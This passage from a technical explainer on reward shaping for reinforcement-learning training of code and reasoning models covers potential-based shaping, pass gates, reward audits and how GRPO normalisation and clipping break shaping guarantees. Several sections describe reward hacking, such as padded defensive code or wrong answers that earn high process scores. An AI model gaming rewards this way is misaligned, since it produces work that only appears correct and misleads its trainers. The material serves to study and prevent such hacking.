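The zeros in the last two rows were guaranteed because subtracting the average leaves only the reward for correctness, and ADOPS computes its corrections from the same answers that the test then ranks. The useful finding comes from the original scores, which show that real step labels often favour the wrong answer.

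Forbes and colleagues re-scored existing answers without training a model, so their results show the incentives under each method but not whether a model trained with either one would learn faster, or learn at all.

### An earlier guarantee that failed

Delta's remaining total is the first step's score, which the model can influence. An older method made a similar mistake. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which was supposed to turn any advice into safe shaping. The learner gradually learns a potential Φ(s, a) from the advice, and receives

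γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

at each step. The potential depends on the action as well as the state. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the method preserves the optimal policy if Φ starts at zero everywhere.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) showed that shaping with an action-dependent potential learned during training doesn't necessarily preserve the optimal policy. The shaping rewards telescope to −Φ(s, a), using the potential's current value. The potential starts at zero, but that matters only for the first action of training. After that, this term differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best.

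They demonstrated this in a maze of four squares, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The DPBA learner never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding Φ(s, a) back when the learner chose an action fixed the problem, but even with good advice, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice.

Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), lets the advice influence the learner's choices at first and fades that influence to zero. PIES learned the best route even with bad advice, and learned it faster with good advice. A security trainer could similarly fade out the credit for defensive tokens. The guarantee would then cover only the end of training, and only if enough training remained to undo any bad habits. The best fading speed also depended on the quality of the advice. In the small maze, bad advice was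 faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, but trainers may not know in advance which kind they have.

### Rewarding only programs that pass

A *gate* gives the dense reward only if the finished program passes the outcome check. With a quality score q between 0 and 1 and a weight w, it adds a total of w × q for a program that passes and zero for one that fails. If some program passes, no failing program can become optimal, but the gate can break ties among passing programs, as the reward of 0.8 + 0.2 × q did.

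Fan and colleagues want this effect. Their algorithm learns from differences in reward between several answers to the same prompt, so when all of them pass, a pass-or-fail reward gives it nothing to learn from. The gated score restores those differences. In security training, though, a score that counts defensive checks would favour the padded version of A over the plain one.

*H²R* (2026) compared gates on mathematics problems. Correct answers received a reward between 0.6 and 1, depending on a process score, and wrong answers received nothing. A process score of 4 is enough for the full bonus, and the paper counts a wrong answer as reward hacking if its score is at least 3.

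| Gate | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a high process score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: wrong answers earn nothing | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The accuracies match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so they may differ by only a few questions. The change in hacking is much larger.

A gate also works only if some programs pass it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, reports that gating stopped reward hacking in one project, partly because the correctness score gave partial credit, which kept the gate open often enough. If a model writes a secure, working program in only 1% of attempts, a batch of eight attempts contains none about 92% of the time, and the dense reward is then zero for the whole batch. The paper suggests supervised training first, partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. In security,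 partial credit based only on ordinary tests would let B and C through.

### Auditing a reward before training

Developers can check a proposed reward without training a model on it:

1. Write down the base objective, the discount, and the value of β if there is a KL penalty.
2. Sample perhaps 16 programs for each of a few hundred prompts. Add programs written to cause trouble, such as padded, useless, insecure and truncated ones, since the untrained model may rarely write them.
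3. Record the rewards that the training algorithm actually receives, after any scaling or clipping. For each program, subtract the base reward from the sum to get G.
4. For each prompt, compare the highest and lowest G. Any difference beyond rounding error means that the reward fails the constant-total test.
5. If it fails, list the pairs in which the program with the lower base reward now has the higher return, or in which a tie has been broken. With a KL penalty, also calculate exp(ΔG / β) for each pair, where ΔG is the difference in their added totals.
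6. Stop some programs halfway, sample several endings for each, and add up only the rewards earned in the ending. If the training algorithm counts rewards from each token onwards, these sums should match too.

The last step catches problems that the whole-program totals hide, as the table shows.

| Method | Spread in G | Spread in the rewards for different endings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate as potential, zero at the end | None | None |
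| RED, with the detector's score as base objective | None | None |
| Refund at the stop token | None | None |
| Average subtracted | None | Yes |
| Delta | Yes | Yes, if the endings start at a new step |
| ADOPS | Yes | Yes |
| Gate | Yes | Yes |

For RED, the base reward has to be subtracted at the last token, where the original outcome reward would have been. For ADOPS and gates, a spread is expected, so the pairs in step 5 matter more.

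A clean audit can't prove a reward is safe, because nobody can sample every program. For methods whose totals cancel on paper, an audit is mainly useful for finding mistakes in the code. Bahrpeyma includes reward normalisation among the parts of modern training that can affect these guarantees, and clipping is a simple example. If the software limits every token's reward to between −0.5 and 0.5, B's refund of 0.9 shrinks to 0.5 and its added total falls from 0.4 to 0, while A's stays at 0.4.

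Truncation can cause a similar error. If B reaches the maximum length just before its stop token, and the software applies the refund only at that token, B ends with −0.5. With SRCode's credits and a refund at the stop token, the error raises the total instead of lowering it, and a truncated version of C keeps nearly all of its 4.0.

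## If the optimum does not move, what does the dense signal still do?

A dense reward that does not change the optimal policy can still speed up or slow down learning, mostly by giving the learner a better or worse initial estimate of which unfinished programs are promising. It adds little once the learner can estimate this well on its own. Common training methods for language models also rescale, average and clip rewards, and each of these steps can break the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

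### A different first guess

Wiewiora worked out in 2003 what shaping does to Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of action values. The learner starts with some number Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step it calculates the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards correcting it.

One such learner receives shaping rewards. A second receives none, but all its starting values in each state s are higher than the first's by Φ(s). The first learner's error contains the extra terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because they are part of its reward. The second learner's error contains the same terms because its values are higher by Φ(s′) in the next state and by Φ(s) in the current one. Given the same experiences, the two learners therefore make identical corrections throughout training. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, since almost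 all common action-selection rules depend only on the differences between action values within a state.

A fixed potential therefore acts as an initial guess that experience gradually overwrites, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that in tasks with a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values keep that growth polynomial.

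Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the optimal value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, and the learning speed still depended on the initial action values. Adding a constant to the potential can also change the speed, even though it doesn't change the ranking of states. Learners that build a model of their environment may benefit more reliably. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a proof that certain forms of shaping speed them up.

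### PPO already has a potential

Language models have far too many states for a table. PPO normally trains a value network instead, which estimates V(s), the average return from an unfinished text. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the usual way to turn these estimates into advantages. Without a discount, it starts by calculating

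δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

for each token, with V set to zero at the end. This is the token's reward plus a shaping reward whose potential is V. The advantage of token t is then

δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the calculation looks. When λ is 1, the sum telescopes to the rewards from token t onwards minus V(s_t), which gives the right update on average however bad V is. A smaller λ reduces the noise, but errors in V then bias the update.

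A potential Φ from a vulnerability detector is thus added to one that is already there. Once the value network has adapted to the shaped rewards, it predicts V − Φ, and δ_t becomes

r_t + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) + (V(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_{t+1})) − (V(s_t) − Φ(s_t))

Every Φ cancels, so for any λ the updates are the same as they would have been without the detector. Before the network has adapted, the detector helps if adding Φ to the network's estimate brings it closer to the true value. This is Wiewiora's result in a form that applies to neural networks.

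Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged but can raise or lower its variance when the updates use the full return and no value network. In a single-step task, for example, a positive potential more than twice as large as any reward makes the updates noisier.

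### A bounds check in two tokens

Suppose the model writes a bounds check in two tokens. The first token includes or omits the lower bound, and the second gets the upper bound right or wrong. Both outcomes are equally likely for each token, and the program earns a reward of 1 only if both bounds are right. The chance of success is 0.25 at the start. It rises to 0.5 if the first token includes the lower bound and falls to 0 if it doesn't.

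If these chances are the potential, and finished programs have a potential of zero, including the lower bound earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The second token then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, so the average total from the first token onwards is 0.25. Omitting the lower bound earns −0.25, and nothing after that. Without the potential, the average total is 0.5 for including the lower bound and 0 for omitting it. Including it is better by 0.5 with or without the potential, so the average update to the first token is the same.

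The noise can differ a lot. The table shows how strongly one sample pushes the model towards the correct upper bound once the lower bound is in place. In the simplest algorithm, when the model is equally likely to choose either option, the push is half the remaining reward after a correct choice and minus half the remaining reward after a wrong one.

| Potential once the lower bound is in place | Push after a right choice | Push after a wrong choice | Average | Standard deviation |
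|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the program will be secure (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Minus the chance that it will be insecure (−0.5) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last row uses the risk-based potential from the previous section, which differs from the potential in the row above by exactly 1 for every unfinished program. Both rows assume a perfect detector, but the risk-based potential doubles the noise at this token, while the one above removes it. A value network would learn to correct for the difference. Trainers without one could add 1 to the risk-based potential of every unfinished program, which does not change the optimum as long as the potential of finished programs stays at zero.

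### Where a detector can still help

The dense signal can most clearly help early in training, when the value network is poor and λ is below 1. At λ = 0.95, a reward counts directly for only 0.6% of its size at a token 100 positions earlier, so almost everything the model learns about that token has to come through the value estimates.

An extreme case of the two-token example has λ = 0 and an untrained network that always predicts zero. Without a potential, the first token gets no signal because the reward arrives only with the second. Adding the potential gives the first token 0.25 for including the lower bound and −0.25 for omitting it, which is correct and free of noise.

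A mistaken detector would have just as much influence. Suppose it estimates the chance of success as 0.1 with the lower bound and 0.6 without it. The reward for the first token is then −0.15 for including the bound and 0.35 for omitting it, so training pushes the model to omit the bound until the value network has learned to compensate.

A detector could also help methods without a value network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several programs for each prompt and compares each program's reward with the group's average. With an outcome reward, every token in a program gets the same advantage. If the model has omitted the lower bound, the second token can no longer affect the result, but GRPO still penalises whichever option the model chose. These penalties average out only over many samples. A detector that spots the omission can set the potential to zero at that point,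 which removes these updates.

GRPO extracts some token-level information without a dense reward. Sullivan and Koller, in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that under mild assumptions, training with GRPO on an outcome reward is equivalent to training with a process reward model. When several samples share an opening, their average reward serves as a score for that opening. Sullivan and Koller also found a flaw in how GRPO weights these scores, and models trained with their correction reached peak performance sooner, still without a dense reward.

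Potential-based shaping does not help a model that never succeeds if training uses full returns. When every program fails, the average update from the outcome reward is zero, and adding a potential does not change that average. The model could then learn from a detector only if training credits each token with just the rewards that soon follow it, or breaks the shaping guarantee in some other way.

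### How training can break the guarantee

GRPO standardises rewards within a group by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If trainers apply this to whole-program returns, adding the same total to every return has no effect, because subtracting the average removes it and the standard deviation doesn't change. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that changes the objective. For fixed rewards, the division changes how much each prompt counts. When rewards depend on the other samples in the group, as a diversity bonus does, it can also change the answers training settles on. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the division moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and trained nine-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the predicted values.

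Standardising the rewards of individual steps causes the larger problem. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) does this across every step of every sample, then adds the result to the outcome advantage. Suppose Programs B and C, with 60 and 110 tokens, both have an added total of 0.4. The average per token is about 0.0047, so subtracting it takes 0.28 from B and 0.52 from C, which puts the shorter program ahead by 0.24. If both totals were exactly zero, the average would also be zero and subtracting it would change nothing.

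Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the remaining rewards. In the previous section's example, the risk-based potential gave Program A rewards of 0.3 and 0.1, Program B rewards of −0.5 and 0.9, and every other token zero. The standard deviation across all 124 tokens is about 0.1, so B's −0.5 becomes about −5 and its refund of 0.9 becomes about 9. The outcome reward, standardised over the same two programs, only ranges from −1 to 1. If each token's update uses only its own standardised reward, training mostly teaches the model to stop generating.

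*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this problem in real training runs. Its shaping rewards telescoped, but the software pooled up to 200 steps and standardised them individually. This produced advantages of 5 to 9 standard deviations, and training collapsed. Scaling down the shaping rewards doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because the standard deviation then shrinks by the same factor. According to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), which builds on that study, not dividing by the standard deviation or dropping groups in which every attempt fails can prevent the collapse.

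Step-level standardisation is safer when every sample has the same number of steps. *SocialRL* (2026) analyses conversations with a fixed number of turns and sums the standardised rewards from each turn onwards. In large groups, this only rescales the update, apart from a remaining bias that is inversely proportional to the group's size. Programs vary in length, so this result doesn't directly apply to them.

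According to *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), when trainers pool process and outcome rewards before standardising them, the spread of one affects the weight of the other. A noisy detector could therefore outweigh the functional tests. Summing step scores, which led to longer answers in section 7, can also cut exploration short when the scores are negative. The paper's method standardises each kind of reward separately and divides the process total by length. It improved accuracy in every setting tested, on mathematics and on multi-step reasoning questions. But dividing by length makes the process total constant only if it was already zero.

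**Averaging by length.** Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length. Each token of a long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short wrong answer (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026). *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that this averaging also affects tokens that several answers share. Short, successful answers have the most influence on a shared opening, which nudges the model towards shorter answers.

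The same division can make an otherwise harmless potential favour one program length over another. Suppose a half-written program has a potential of 0.5, and the model can finish it at a total of either 50 or 100 tokens. Both versions fail. From the branching point onwards, each earns −0.5, so without averaging, training favours neither. With averaging, the short version's next token gets −0.01 and the long version's gets −0.005, so training favours the longer failure. If the potential were negative, it would favour the shorter one.

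A variant called Dr. GRPO drops both the length averaging and the division by the standard deviation, but its updates are noisier. Some recent work makes only one of these changes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, drops the division by the standard deviation but keeps the length averaging and the clipping.

Trainers often update a model several times on one batch of samples, so the model no longer matches the version that generated them. They correct for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they clip that ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. Han and Hu show that with clipped ratios, adding a constant to the reward can change the average update.

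Take a choice between two tokens that both had a probability of 0.5 and now have 0.7 and 0.3. The ratios are 1.4 and 0.6. If both tokens earn the same reward of 1, the average push towards the first one is

0.5 × 1.4 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0

as it should be. After clipping, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the push is 0.18 − 0.28 = −0.10. Because a potential shifts the remaining reward equally for both tokens, it now affects the update, by +0.05 if the potential is 0.5. The problem vanishes when the old and new probabilities agree, as they should on the first update from fresh samples. Han and Hu point out that they may differ even then, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can calculate slightly different probabilities.

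**Mismatched discounts** can reward or penalise length, as Section 2 showed. Some researchers accept the mismatch deliberately. *SHAPE* (2026), for example, makes the discount depend on length and reports better results on reasoning benchmarks with fewer tokens.

**Training the potential alongside the policy.** A changing potential is safe if trainers record its values as the model writes, but some methods estimate it afterwards from the same samples they train on. *PGPO* (2026), for example, estimates it from groups of attempts that pass through the same state. Suppose the potential of a state is the average return of the samples that pass through it, and only one sample does. The potential then equals that sample's return, so the two cancel and the model learns nothing from the sample from that state onward, whether it succeeded or failed.

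### Models that stop short of the optimum

Even if none of this goes wrong, the theorem doesn't determine which model training produces. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) states as a corollary that potential-based shaping doesn't affect whether an algorithm converges. But trainers stop after a fixed budget, usually well before convergence, and by then two rewards with the same optimum can produce different models. For example, in Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment in section 7, rewarding the share of tests passed gave worse results than rewarding only complete success.

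In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. With the base reward alone, it tended to run with its legs turned inward, probably because this kept it from falling early in training, but the habit later hurt it in fast turns. Adding potential-based rewards for posture corrected the gait. The shaping used a discount of 1 and the learner used 0.99, so the guarantee didn't strictly hold, but Jeon and colleagues found that matching the two discounts made training less stable. In security training, a similar habit might be a style of input handling that passes early tests and is hard to unlearn.

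Preserving the optimum seems to keep behaviour closer to what the outcome reward alone would produce. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained small models to identify a hidden target by paying for information from tools, a task for which they could calculate the best strategy exactly. Models trained on the outcome came closest to that strategy, with or without additional potential-based process rewards. Models rewarded for the immediate progress of each step came closest to a strategy of planning only one step ahead.

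They then varied the discount, which sets how much credit a step receives for later progress. At 0.5 or less, the models mostly matched the short-sighted strategy, and at 0.7 or more they mostly matched the best one. By 0.95, the reward no longer favoured a wrong action in any of the test situations, and raising the discount further changed little. The tasks were small and structured, with a hand-written scorer. The researchers also tested a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but not with the potential-based reward.

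### How much faster does learning get?

Early studies of potential-based shaping mostly used grids and other simple problems, and usually reported much faster learning. Jeon and colleagues found that it sped up learning only marginally on the humanoid but made training more reliable. The variance between training runs was about half that with ordinary shaping or no shaping, and results stayed good when the shaping weight ranged from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Ordinary shaping at high weights made the robot run worse.

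The strongest recent evidence comes from *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, which used simulated robot arms. A small vision-language model labelled which of two images was closer to the goal, and the potential was trained on these labels. With the outcome reward alone, many runs never reached the goal. The potential sped up learning on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where the labels were no better than chance. Adding the learned scores directly to the reward, instead of using them as a potential, worked about as well on two tasks but led to worse policies on three others.

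In a separate test on one task, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a judge whose accuracy they could set. Learning was clearly faster when the judge was at least 60% accurate. When every judgement was wrong, the arm learned slowly at first but eventually did better than with no potential, perhaps because even bad guidance made it explore more. The researchers kept the potential below the reward for reaching the goal, so that reaching it still earned a positive net reward when the potential dropped to zero.

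These robot arms learned with an algorithm that relies heavily on estimated action values, where a potential has the most influence. A code model trained with GRPO on whole-program returns has no such estimates, so it may gain much less from an equally accurate detector.
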